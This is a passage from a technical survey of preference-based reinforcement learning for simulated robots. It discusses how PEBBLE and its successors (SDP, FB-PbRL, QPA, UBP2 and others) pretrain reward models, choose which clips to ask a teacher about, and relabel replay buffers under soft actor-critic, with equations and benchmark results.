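Camera images are likely to be worse, because the distance between two images depends on how many pixels change and by how much. A moving shadow could increase that distance more than a closing gripper does. This too is an inference, since B-Pref uses only direct measurements such as joint positions, and Lee and colleagues leave images to future work. They also leave out sparse rewards, because those make exploration harder.

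Another problem is that seeking novelty may seldom lead an agent to the states the task needs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on data recorded from a novelty-seeking agent. That agent used random network distillation, which rewards it for reaching states where a second network still makes large prediction errors. In one environment, a four-room maze called PointMass, a point starts at the top left and has to reach the centre of a given room. Most of the recorded states were near the start, and very few were in the bottom-right room.

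After 2,000 comparisons, the agent scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room, 753 for the bottom left and 598 for the top right, but only 6 for the bottom right. The best of five other preference-based methods scored 78 there. In a separate comparison, five methods that received true rewards instead of preferences also struggled with this goal, because the data contained almost no states from that room. The best of them scored 236.

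PEBBLE is less exposed to this failure because it keeps collecting experience after the questions start, whereas these agents had only the recordings. It also uses a different novelty reward. But if its 10,000 steps of exploration never reached the equivalent of the bottom-right room, the teacher couldn't see it in the first questions either.

### Telling the reward model what poor behaviour looks like

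Since PEBBLE's reward model starts from random weights, the teacher has to spend some early answers on establishing that aimless movement is bad. Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), supplies this information without asking anyone:

1. A random policy collects 50,000 transitions.
2. SDP labels every one of them with the lowest reward the task allows, which is 0 here, and trains the reward model to predict that number.
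3. The same transitions go into the replay buffer. The agent then acts and trains for a while, which changes its behaviour.
4. The teacher sees clips only of the new behaviour, so no answers go to waste on movements already labelled as poor.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF and two other extensions of PEBBLE, and tested them on nine tasks with a scripted teacher. They compared these with versions without SDP that already had a head start, since those versions also received the 50,000 transitions and the listed settings include 9,000 steps of unsupervised exploration.

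SDP significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and it never made a significant difference for the worse. These are the average final scores on the Control Suite tasks over five runs:

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | SURF | SURF with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 48 | 226 | 534 | 83 | 324 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | 202 | 436 |
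| Cheetah, run | 200 | 583 | 705 | 643 | 682 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | 551 | 768 |

The differences in final score were not statistically significant on Cheetah, or for SURF on Quadruped. In Meta-World, SDP raised PEBBLE's success rate at hammering from 10% to 66% with 7,500 queries, and at locking a door from 38% to 80% with 500. The success rate at opening a drawer rose from 4% to only 36% with 1,000 queries.

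Teaching the network to output zero doesn't fully explain the gains. When Muslimani and Taylor replaced the real transitions with random numbers in this step, final performance was significantly worse. Setting all the weights to zero also worked badly. In another test on Walker, they put the transitions into PEBBLE's replay buffer with a reward of 0 but didn't pretrain the reward model, and the average score was only 104.

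SDP labels its data with zero reward, so it depends on the data being poor. The label is almost exact for random actions on Cheetah. On Quadruped, some random actions earned close to the maximum reward of 1, but SDP still helped. It failed when the data came from a fully trained Cheetah policy. Data from a related task can also work. Transitions from a partly trained policy for making Walker stand were about as useful for teaching it to walk as random transitions from the walking task.

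Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people, 12 of whom had a background in AI or machine learning. In sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours, participants trained agents to swing up and balance either a pendulum, with 40 queries, or a pole on a cart, with 48. Each participant trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE alone. SDP did significantly better on both tasks, in either final score or speed of learning. The tasks are very simple, chosen so that a few dozen answers would be enough, but the participants were not the study's authors. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than their authors.

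### Learning where actions lead before learning the task

Yang and colleagues make more ambitious use of reward-free data. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns what the robot's actions lead to, then uses preferences to infer which outcomes are good.

The first stage learns the successor measure, *M*, which is the discounted number of future visits to each state and action, given where the agent starts and how it behaves. Multiplying the expected visits by the reward for each visit gives the value of an action:

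$$Q_r(s, a) = \sum_{s', a'} M(s, a, s', a')\; r(s', a')$$

If an action leads to three discounted visits worth 2 points each and one worth −1 point, its value is 5. *M* contains no rewards, so the agent can learn it before anyone has defined a task.

A table of *M* for a robot would be impossibly large. FB-PbRL builds on the Forward-Backward method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021 and which approximates *M* with two neural networks. The forward network *F* describes where an action leads, and the backward network *B* describes each state as a possible destination. The product of their outputs approximates *M*. A reward function then reduces to a single vector *z*, the average of *B* weighted by reward, and the value of an action becomes

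$$Q_r(s, a) = F(s, a, z)^{\top} z$$

Here *z* has 100 numbers for Walker and PointMass and 50 for the other robots. Finding it from preferences takes the familiar cross-entropy loss. Let *b⁺* be the average output of *B* over the segment the teacher preferred, and *b⁻* the average over the other. The loss is

$$L = -\log \text{logistic}\big( z^{\top} b^+ - z^{\top} b^- \big)$$

This is equivalent to the usual preference loss if the reward is a weighted sum of *B*'s outputs and those outputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, which the pretraining encourages. While *B* stays fixed, the loss is also convex in *z*, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. PEBBLE's reward network has more than 130,000 weights, which is a lot to fit from a few hundred answers.

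In practice, searching for *z* alone wasn't enough, because the pretrained networks are general and the search often ended far from the states in the clips. Yang and colleagues therefore also adjust *F* and *B* during the preference stage. They compared both versions with five earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, using 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher:

| Robot (average of four tasks) | Best earlier method | Search for *z* only | Search and adjustment |
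|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |

In an experiment on Quadruped with short segments of 25 steps, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

FB-PbRL, however, pretrains on five million transitions per robot, 500 times as many as PEBBLE collects during exploration. At 50 steps per second, the playback speed of PEBBLE's clips, that is about 28 hours of movement, compared with a little over three minutes for PEBBLE. Pretraining took around 20 hours of computing, though the same pretrained model can be used for every task on that robot. The tradeoff is reasonable in simulation, where robot experience is easier to get than human answers, but much less attractive on a physical robot.

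The results with real human labels are less clear. With 200 human comparisons on a Meta-World button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and an earlier method 70%. FB-PbRL did better in one of two tests in which a robot hand turns a pen and worse in the other. In the pen tests, 60% and 55% of the human choices contradicted the task's true reward. Mostly wrong labels can hardly explain good performance, so much of it probably came from the recorded behaviour, which FB-PbRL partly imitated in these tests.

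FB-PbRL mainly works offline, so it competes with PEBBLE only indirectly. In a preliminary online version, the agent collected its own experience and averaged 665 on the four Quadruped tasks, compared with 284 for Preference PPO. Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with PEBBLE.

### Exploring and asking at the same time

PEBBLE's exploration ignores the task, so the agent may spend its practice on states the teacher has no useful opinion about. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate exploration phase and uses uncertainty to guide the agent while the teacher is answering questions. The agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to score several possible courses of action. Each score is the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's movements and the value of what comes later.

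Every answer changes the reward model and so changes where the agent explores next. UBP2 needs no recordings or pretrained models, and once the feedback budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy. Nabail and colleagues report that, with simulated preferences on Meta-World, UBP2 succeeds earlier on most tasks than methods that don't plan ahead or that plan without the uncertainty bonus. However, planning takes extra computation at every step, and the agent's first questions are still about clips it made without any guidance from a teacher.

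## Choosing which clips to compare, and when

In the Control Suite, PEBBLE finishes its exploration phase with ten episodes of recorded movement. These contain 9,510 clips of 50 steps each, which make about 45 million possible pairs. The teacher will judge at most 140 of those pairs in the first session. PEBBLE must choose which pairs to show, how long the clips should be, and how many comparisons to collect before retraining the reward model.

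The best question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of information. Lee and colleagues explain that computing it is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the agent might do after learning from the answer. Practical methods instead choose questions likely to change the reward model.

### Four rules for picking pairs

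The simplest rule, uniform sampling, picks pairs at random. The other three draw a large batch of random pairs and keep only some of them.

Ensemble disagreement keeps the pairs on which the reward networks differ most. If network *i* gives a probability *Pᵢ* that the teacher prefers σ¹, and P̄ is the average over *n* networks, the score is the variance:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (P_i - \bar{P})^2$$

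Entropy sampling needs only one preference predictor, and keeps the pairs on which it is closest to undecided:

$$H(P) = -P \log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

This is 1 bit when *P* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *P* approaches 0 or 1. The two scores can rank the same pairs differently:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Disagreement | Entropy of network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
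| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

Pair A ranks first by entropy and last by disagreement. All three networks give each clip in pair A about an even chance of being preferred, perhaps because its two strides are equally good. On pair B, two networks confidently predict one answer and the third predicts the other.

There are reasons to choose either pair. The gradient of the preference loss is the prediction minus the label, so for pair A its size is 0.5 whichever clip the teacher prefers. But if the teacher calls the clips equal, the label is also 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Any answer to pair B will show that at least one network is wrong, but three networks are a small sample for estimating variance.

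A rule that scores pairs one at a time can also fill a session with near-duplicates, such as 70 versions of the same stumble. Coverage sampling tries to prevent this by picking pairs one after another so that every pair in the batch ends up close to a chosen one. To measure how close two pairs are, it joins all the states in each pair's two segments into one list of numbers and takes the straight-line distance between the two lists. Hybrid rules first narrow the batch to uncertain pairs, then apply coverage sampling to those.

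PEBBLE uses entropy by default, while SURF and Christiano's method use disagreement.

### How much the choice matters

Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling in PEBBLE, with ten runs of each. On Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, the two uncertainty-based rules, disagreement and entropy, did better than uniform sampling. On Walker and Cheetah, which are easier, they did no better, much as Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari games. Similarly, in Meta-World, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on the other four tasks.

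B-Pref added coverage sampling and two hybrid rules, and tested all six rules on Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy sampling again did best. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and made selecting pairs slower.

The distance measure may be partly responsible. If two clips show the same gait half a stride apart, their states differ at every step, so coverage sampling treats them as very different. Swapping the order of the two segments also changes the distance, a flaw that Lee and colleagues expect to matter little in practice.

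In B-Pref, one scripted teacher labeled nearly equal clips as ties. The uncertainty-based rules selected more of these pairs than the other rules did, so they received fewer clear preferences, but they still produced higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that the uncertain pairs were more informative for the reward model. Unlike the scripted teacher, a person may get tired or start guessing after watching many indistinguishable pairs.

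Choosing clips carefully often helps only a little. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who want different things, picks pairs of clips at random by default. An entropy rule that chose from ten times as many candidate pairs improved performance modestly, but random choice achieved most of the return. The paper concludes that how much behaviour each query covers matters much more than which clips the program picks.

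### How long the clips should be

On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned more from full segments than from single steps, which supports using longer clips. B-Pref kept PEBBLE's 50-step clips for locomotion but lengthened the Meta-World clips from 10 steps to 25.

Comparisons of this kind hold the number of queries fixed, which favours long clips. A person who answers 1,400 queries, each with two one-second clips, watches about 47 minutes of video, and doubling the clip length would double that. Moving from single states to short clips adds little to the teacher's viewing time, but ten-second clips may not be worth the extra time.

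### How many questions per session

PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every session. In the locomotion tasks, sessions are 20,000 steps apart. With a budget of 1,400 queries, Walker and Cheetah have 10 sessions of 140 queries, and Quadruped has 20 sessions of 70. For most Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE uses 64 queries every 2,400 steps.

Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues asked more questions early on and fewer later. Early answers can steer more of the training, but they concern clumsy behaviour that the agent will soon leave behind. Lee and colleagues tested both directions in B-Pref, using an error-free scripted teacher. With *t* as the current step and *T* as the episode length, the number of questions in a session was roughly proportional to

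$$\frac{T}{T+t} \;\; \text{(decreasing)} \qquad\qquad \frac{T+t}{T} \;\; \text{(increasing)}$$

The total number of comparisons stayed the same, but the decreasing schedule doubled the size of the first session and the increasing schedule halved it. Neither brought a large gain in most environments. Lee and colleagues suggest trying a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress, since a fixed formula doesn't account for whether the agent is still learning to stand or already walks well.

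The gap between sessions matters too, because new comparisons are of little use until the robot's behaviour changes and it begins to visit different states. For this reason, *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model as the teacher for a simulated four-legged robot, updates the reward model 100 times less often than the policy.

### Questions about movements the agent has abandoned

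Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the small gains from uncertainty-based selection. PEBBLE can draw its clips from old experience as well as new, so the pairs that would most improve the reward model overall may show movements that the current policy no longer makes. Correcting the reward for those movements does little for the agent. Christiano's robots largely avoided this problem because on-policy training uses fresh behaviour. PEBBLE reuses old experience from its replay buffer, which reduces the amount of new experience it needs but introduces the problem.

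Hu and colleagues first show this in a small navigation task. An agent must travel from the point (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most 1 unit in each direction per step. It receives only eight answers, one per session, about segments of five steps. Whether the program chose segments by uniform sampling or by disagreement, most of them lay outside the area that the current policy was visiting. When it chose only recently collected segments, the agent learned much faster.

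They support the idea with a bound on the error in the value function. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let α be the average error in estimating the value that the learned reward implies, over the same states and actions. Then

$$\text{average value error} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With PEBBLE's discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 100ε + α. A small reward error on the current policy's path can therefore add up to a large error in value, while reward errors elsewhere don't affect the bound. But the bound covers only the evaluation of the current policy. To decide whether to try something new, an agent also needs reasonable rewards for states it has rarely visited. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition for their method, not as a guarantee that the policy will improve.

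Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), makes three changes:

1. **Recent clips.** QPA picks segments at random from the most recent trajectories, ten on most tasks. On Walker, that covers the last 10,000 of the 20,000 steps between sessions. It needs only one reward network, because it doesn't measure disagreement.
2. **Hybrid replay.** Half of the transitions used in each policy update come from the same recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. The value function therefore gets more practice where the teacher has just corrected the reward.
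3. **Shortened clips.** QPA cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair, using a technique adapted from SURF.

With a scripted teacher and five runs per method, QPA had the highest average among the preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget. These are some of the final scores, with success rates for the two Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
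|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

Results varied widely between runs. On the drawer-opening task, the standard deviation was over 40 percentage points for all three preference-based methods, so QPA's seven-point lead over PEBBLE is weak evidence that QPA is better. PEBBLE also chose clips by disagreement in these runs, not by its default entropy rule.

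QPA also changes the replay and shortens the clips, so the table doesn't isolate the gain from choosing recent clips. To measure it, Hu and colleagues added only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE and tested it on Walker walking, Walker running and Cheetah running. Performance improved considerably. The current policy also assigned much higher probability to the actions in the chosen clips, which confirms that the rule worked as intended. In further tests, hybrid replay alone helped slightly on some tasks, but the full result required combining it with recent clips.

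Performance on the locomotion tasks fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, rather than taking them all from recent clips. A teacher who sees only recent clips can't point out something better in the agent's past, but an improving agent's old behaviour is mostly worse than its new behaviour. The agent still finds new behaviour through soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions, and removing that bonus hurt QPA.

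Clips can be too recent. Hu and colleagues note that segments from a very small set of recent trajectories tend to resemble each other, which makes comparing them less informative. On the Quadruped running task, however, a set of 50 trajectories was too large.

In a small test with human teachers, QPA learned noticeably better than PEBBLE with 100 answers on Cheetah. The teachers were two people from the research team, who could skip pairs they found hard to judge. Skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100.

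### What else a question could aim for

Disagreement and entropy are rough measures of what an answer would teach. A more exact one is information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model. For *M* equally plausible reward models, it is

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the correct reward model were known. For pair A in the earlier example, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For pair B, the average probability is 0.7, and the gain is 0.88 − 0.61 = 0.27 bits. Choosing pairs by information gain therefore avoids questions where every model predicts a probability near 0.5, which entropy sampling would ask first.

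Good estimates need many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with a method called PreferenceEKF. It trains a reward network on a small set of answers and records how the weights change, then uses those changes to find 200 main directions in which to vary the network. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity as measurements arrive, keeps a probability distribution over how far to move the network along each direction and updates it after each answer. The program draws 100 reward models from this distribution and asks the question with the highest information gain.

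Zhou and Biyik tested this with 60 queries on each of 12 sets of recorded behaviour, using noisy simulated answers. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen preferences as well as or better than four other ways of representing uncertainty, and trained about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. They also tried choosing queries by disagreement and by entropy, but information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

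But better predictions didn't lead to better policies when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards. All the methods performed similarly, equal to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This fits the argument by Hu and colleagues that a reward model can improve overall without helping the policy. Zhou and Biyik didn't run PEBBLE itself, and the closest method they tested was the ensemble. Their agents also learned from fixed recordings, so the choice of questions couldn't influence what the robot did next.

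*OPRIDE* (2026), another method for recorded data, addresses the same objection. It looks for disagreement between value functions instead of reward models, so that each answer gives as much information as possible about the best policy. Two reward models that differ only in how they score pointless movements may still lead to the same behaviour, and then there is no need to ask which is right.

UBP2, the planning method that explores while the teacher answers, favours clips the teacher is likely to prefer. Its rule combines that likelihood with the reward model's uncertainty, and ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer instead of a random batch. Nabail and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-World tasks. Averaged over a million training steps, its success rate was 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 62% for MRN, two extensions of PEBBLE. They didn't include PEBBLE itself in the comparison.

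The selection rule alone can't account for most of that lead, because UBP2 also plans ahead. Without the rule, its average fell to 69%. The largest drop was in sweeping an object into a hole, from 36% to 11%, though these figures are uncertain because they come from only five runs. Replacing the rule with entropy sampling cut UBP2's success rate at opening a door to 0.1%, although PEBBLE learned that task with entropy sampling.

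All these rules assume the teacher can answer the question. Entropy sampling in particular picks pairs that the model rates as nearly equal, and people may be unable to tell such clips apart. *DAPPER* (2025) trains a separate network on the pairs that the teacher couldn't distinguish, uses it to predict which new pairs will be easy to judge, and shows those more often. It also rewards the agent for behaviour that is easy to judge.

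Clips from a single policy tend to look alike, so DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch each time the reward model changes and compares clips from different policies. In experiments with a simulated legged robot, it learned with fewer queries than earlier methods and was the only method that learned consistently as the clips became harder to tell apart. Its policies also ran on a real robot. Retraining from scratch loses much of the benefit PEBBLE gets from continuing to train one policy, so DAPPER needs more simulation but less of the teacher's time.

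## Reusing old experience when the reward changes

Every round of answers changes the reward model, and therefore the rewards for everything the agent has already done. PEBBLE keeps its old experience and recomputes the rewards. This is necessary because of how its learning algorithm uses stored rewards.

### Soft actor-critic

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm's aim as succeeding at a task while acting as randomly as possible, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. The algorithm trains two kinds of network. The value function, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and the policy learns to choose actions with high values.

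The value function learns from transitions drawn at random from the replay buffer. For a transition from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, training moves Q(s, a) towards

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,\bar{V}(s'), \qquad \bar{V}(s') = \bar{Q}(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

The target is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state. The last term is a bonus for randomness, scaled by α, which is larger when the policy π gives the chosen action a low probability. The bar marks a second, slowly changing copy of the value function. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses this copy because it makes training more stable.

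The current policy picks the action *a′* each time, rather than taking it from the buffer, so the algorithm can learn from a transition that a much older and worse policy produced. Only the stored reward *r* can be out of date.

The policy then moves towards choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). With α at 0.1, PEBBLE's starting value, an action whose Q is 0.3 higher than another's becomes about 20 times as likely as the other.

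### What an outdated reward does

Suppose the agent once took action A in some state, and the reward model at that time gave it a reward of 0.6. The teacher has since judged this kind of movement less favorably, and the new model gives it −0.2. After the update, the agent tried action B in the same state and received 0.1. Both actions lead to states with a value of 10, and the discount factor is 0.99.

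| | With the stored reward | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Target for A | 0.6 + 9.9 = 10.5 | −0.2 + 9.9 = 9.7 |
| Target for B | 0.1 + 9.9 = 10.0 | 0.1 + 9.9 = 10.0 |
| Policy's preference at α = 0.1 | A, by about 150 to 1 | B, by about 20 to 1 |

The old reward makes the policy favour the action that the teacher has just rejected. The error also spreads to earlier steps. If the policy keeps choosing A, the value of this state is 0.8 too high, so the target for the step before is too high by 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.79. Ten steps back, the error is still 0.72. If the rewards at every step of a long movement were 0.8 too high, the errors would add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. PEBBLE's predicted rewards never exceed 1, so they can add up to at most 100.

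New experience corrects this only slowly. If the buffer holds 200,000 transitions and the reward model last changed 20,000 steps ago, nine out of ten stored rewards come from earlier models, so a random batch of 1,024 transitions contains about 100 up-to-date rewards. If action A appears nine times with an old reward of 0.6 and once with the current reward of −0.2, the value function fits the average, 0.52.

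Researchers call a reward that changes during training non-stationary. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues point out that soft actor-critic learns efficiently because it reuses past experience, but that this reuse also makes it handle non-stationary rewards poorly.

### Recomputing the rewards

Relabelling is PEBBLE's solution. After each update of the reward model, the program goes through the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's prediction:

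$$(s, a, r, s') \;\rightarrow\; (s, a, \hat{r}_\psi(s, a), s')$$

The recorded states and actions stay the same when the reward changes, and they remain accurate. If a certain push on the knee joint made the robot fall over, it would do so whatever the teacher wanted.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, says PEBBLE's main limitation is the large amount of computation needed for relabelling. This seems overstated for the networks in PEBBLE's own experiments. The three reward networks have roughly 150,000 weights each, so relabelling a million transitions takes about 450 billion multiplications. In B-Pref's locomotion tasks, the value network has over a million weights and trains on batches of 1,024, so passing one batch through it once takes more than a billion multiplications. Relabelling therefore takes about as much computation as 400 such passes. With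 an update at every step, training needs at least 20,000 passes between two feedback sessions, so relabelling accounts for 2% of the computation or less.

The computation needed for relabelling grows faster than the length of the run, because each relabelling covers all the experience collected so far. With 20 sessions spaced 20,000 steps apart, the program computes 20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4.2 million rewards. Doubling the number of sessions at the same spacing would raise this to 16.4 million.

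Relabeling old experience takes more computation when the reward model is larger. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, train a simulated arm with soft actor-critic and a reward model that judges camera images, using rankings from a vision-language model. They limit how many images the buffer can hold to bound memory, storage and the computation needed to process rewards, so the oldest experience eventually drops out.

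Another option, used in the Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues, is to predict the reward each time a transition is drawn instead of storing rewards. This prevents outdated rewards just as well, but it repeats predictions because training draws the same transition many times. At PEBBLE's batch size, 20,000 updates would require about 20 million reward predictions, whereas relabelling a buffer of a million transitions once requires one million.

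The Atari system also sampled some transitions more often than others, based on the value function's error on each one when it entered the buffer or was last sampled. A change in the reward model could make these priorities outdated even though the rewards were current.

Relabelling is still used, including with other algorithms and teachers. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) applies it to deep Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that learns a value for each available action, and uses a language model to supply the preferences. The first experience in the buffer comes from an agent trained on an arbitrary stand-in reward, so training on it without relabelling would teach the wrong task.

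### How this saves the teacher's time

Relabelling saves human effort by letting the policy learn from each answer sooner, although it gives the reward model no new labels to learn from. Each answer changes the rewards of similar movements throughout the buffer, so the agent can learn to avoid a bad habit from hundreds of old examples, without repeating it and receiving a lower reward each time.

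Outdated rewards also affect the next questions the teacher gets. If they keep the policy dragging one leg, the next clips will show more leg-dragging, and the teacher will use up answers on a fault that earlier answers already covered. A policy that has learned from the updated rewards produces clips with new faults to correct.

### Throwing old data away instead

On-policy algorithms avoid outdated rewards by discarding old experience. When Preference PPO learns Quadruped in B-Pref, 16 simulated copies of the robot each take 500 steps. The algorithm trains on those 8,000 transitions, then empties the buffer and collects new ones, so all the rewards in a batch are recent. Such algorithms need so much experience because they keep discarding it, and Haarnoja and colleagues add that the number of samples required rises with the difficulty of the task.

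Christiano and colleagues accepted this drawback because other researchers had already used such algorithms successfully with changing rewards. Their robots learned with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. This may not be enough when the reward changes, because a policy that has settled on one gait will seldom try the gait that a later reward model would score higher. Christiano and colleagues therefore tuned the algorithm's bonus for random actions, the only one of its usual settings that they changed.

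Old rewards also affect on-policy learning to some extent. Preference PPO trains a value function whose weights carry over from one batch to the next. But it bases each update on fresh rewards, and Lee and colleagues describe it as more robust to changes in the reward than soft actor-critic.

### PEBBLE's test on Quadruped

Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of relabelling in the original PEBBLE experiments. They trained Quadruped to walk with 1,400 queries, ten times for each version of the method, and added one component at a time:

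1. **The base method.** Soft actor-critic learned from the reward model's predictions, and old transitions kept their old rewards.
2. **With relabelling.** Performance improved significantly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the agent's robustness to changes in the reward model.
3. **With relabelling and pretraining.** The agent learned faster still and also reached a higher final level. Lee and colleagues think that more varied clips led to a better reward model.

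All three versions had the same number of queries, so extra answers can't explain the first improvement. That improvement is good evidence that outdated rewards hindered learning on this task and that relabelling fixed much of the problem.

The order of the steps limits what the test can show about pretraining. Without relabelling, the buffer would still contain 10,000 novelty rewards when the agent began learning the task, so pretraining on its own might help much less, or even do harm. The test also did not include a version that deleted old transitions after each update, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from correct rewards and how much from more data.

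A test on one task also can't show how much relabelling helps on others. Quadruped is harder than Walker or Cheetah, so its reward model may keep changing for longer. On an easy task, where the first few sessions settle most of the reward, relabelling would matter less because old and new rewards would soon agree. It might matter more in Meta-World, where PEBBLE updates the reward model every 5,000 steps in B-Pref, compared with every 20,000 on Walker and 30,000 on Quadruped. The teacher in the Quadruped test was also a program that never made a mistake.

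Muslimani and Taylor provide some evidence from a second task, Walker. SDP puts zero-reward transitions into the buffer, and these normally receive new rewards along with everything else. When they were left at zero throughout training, the agent performed worse, probably because the error in those first rewards never went away. But the teacher in this test gave numerical scores instead of comparisons, and only part of the buffer was out of date.

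### The value function lags behind

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the buffer but not the value function, whose weights still reflect the old rewards. In the earlier example, the target for action A falls from 10.5 to 9.7 as soon as its reward changes from 0.6 to −0.2. That calculation holds the next state's value at 10. In practice, that value also reflects the old rewards and takes time to adjust.

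The slow copy of the value function delays the adjustment. With PEBBLE's settings in B-Pref, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network at every second update. Suppose a new reward model lowers every reward by 0.8, so that every value should eventually fall by 80. Even if the main network always matched its targets perfectly, those targets would contain 99% of the copy's remaining error, so each move would remove only 0.005% of that error (0.5% of 1%). Half of the error would remain after about 28,000 updates. With one update per step, PEBBLE makes fewer updates than this between two sessions on Walker and only slightly more on Quadruped.

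The value function takes longest to adjust to a uniform change like this, but the change does little harm because the ranking of actions stays the same. Differences in value between actions in the same state usually matter more, and those that depend mainly on immediate rewards adjust much sooner. Hu and colleagues' hybrid replay helps by training the value function more on recent transitions.

The reward changes most at the end of the exploration phase, when the first learned reward replaces the novelty reward. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RIME*, an extension of PEBBLE for unreliable answers, that PEBBLE resets the value function at this point and keeps only the policy. The new value function starts untrained and learns from a reward model trained on very few answers, so it can steer the policy away from the useful movements practised during exploration. In their tests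 on Walker and Quadruped, with 30% of the answers wrong, performance dropped noticeably at the switch.

RIME avoids the reset by training the reward model to predict the novelty reward during exploration. When the questions begin, the value function and the reward model are already consistent, and the answers then change both gradually. Performance dropped less, and the agents recovered faster.

### New mistakes reach old data

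Relabelling applies whatever the reward model has learned, including its errors. If the new model wrongly gives a high reward to crouching, every crouch in the buffer gets a high reward at once. The model must also assign rewards to many old movements unlike anything in the clips the teacher saw. Without relabelling, rewards from earlier models would dilute the new model's errors, but they would dilute its corrections just as much. The next relabelling replaces all the faulty rewards if the teacher's new answers have corrected the model by then.

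The value function tends to make these errors worse, because the policy favours the actions with the highest estimates, which are often the ones the reward model has overrated. *OPRIDE*, which uses a learned reward to label a fixed set of recorded behaviour, counters this by lowering the discount factor for transitions where its value estimates vary most, so the agent gives less weight to future rewards there. A reward that is 0.05 too high at every step inflates the value by 5 when the discount factor is 0.99, but by only 0.5 when it is 0.9. SEER, the method in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning Via Aligned Experience Estimation*, uses a conservative value estimate instead.

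Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, trace some of the overestimation to reward models that fit the earliest answers too closely. The risk is greater when all the questions concern the current policy's behaviour. Their method, PoLiCER, favours such questions, so it also monitors the value function's outputs to decide when to reset a reward model and the value function trained on it. The reset discards errors that relabelling can't correct but keeps the teacher's earlier answers to train the replacement. PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks.

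## Ties, doubtful labels and label smoothing

PEBBLE and SURF both treat a clear choice from the teacher as correct and record it as 1 or 0. The only other label in either method is 0.5, which stands for a tie. Neither method, as published, uses label smoothing, which replaces a 1 with a less certain number such as 0.95. Lee and colleagues later tried it on PEBBLE in the B-Pref benchmark.

### Ties and skipped pairs

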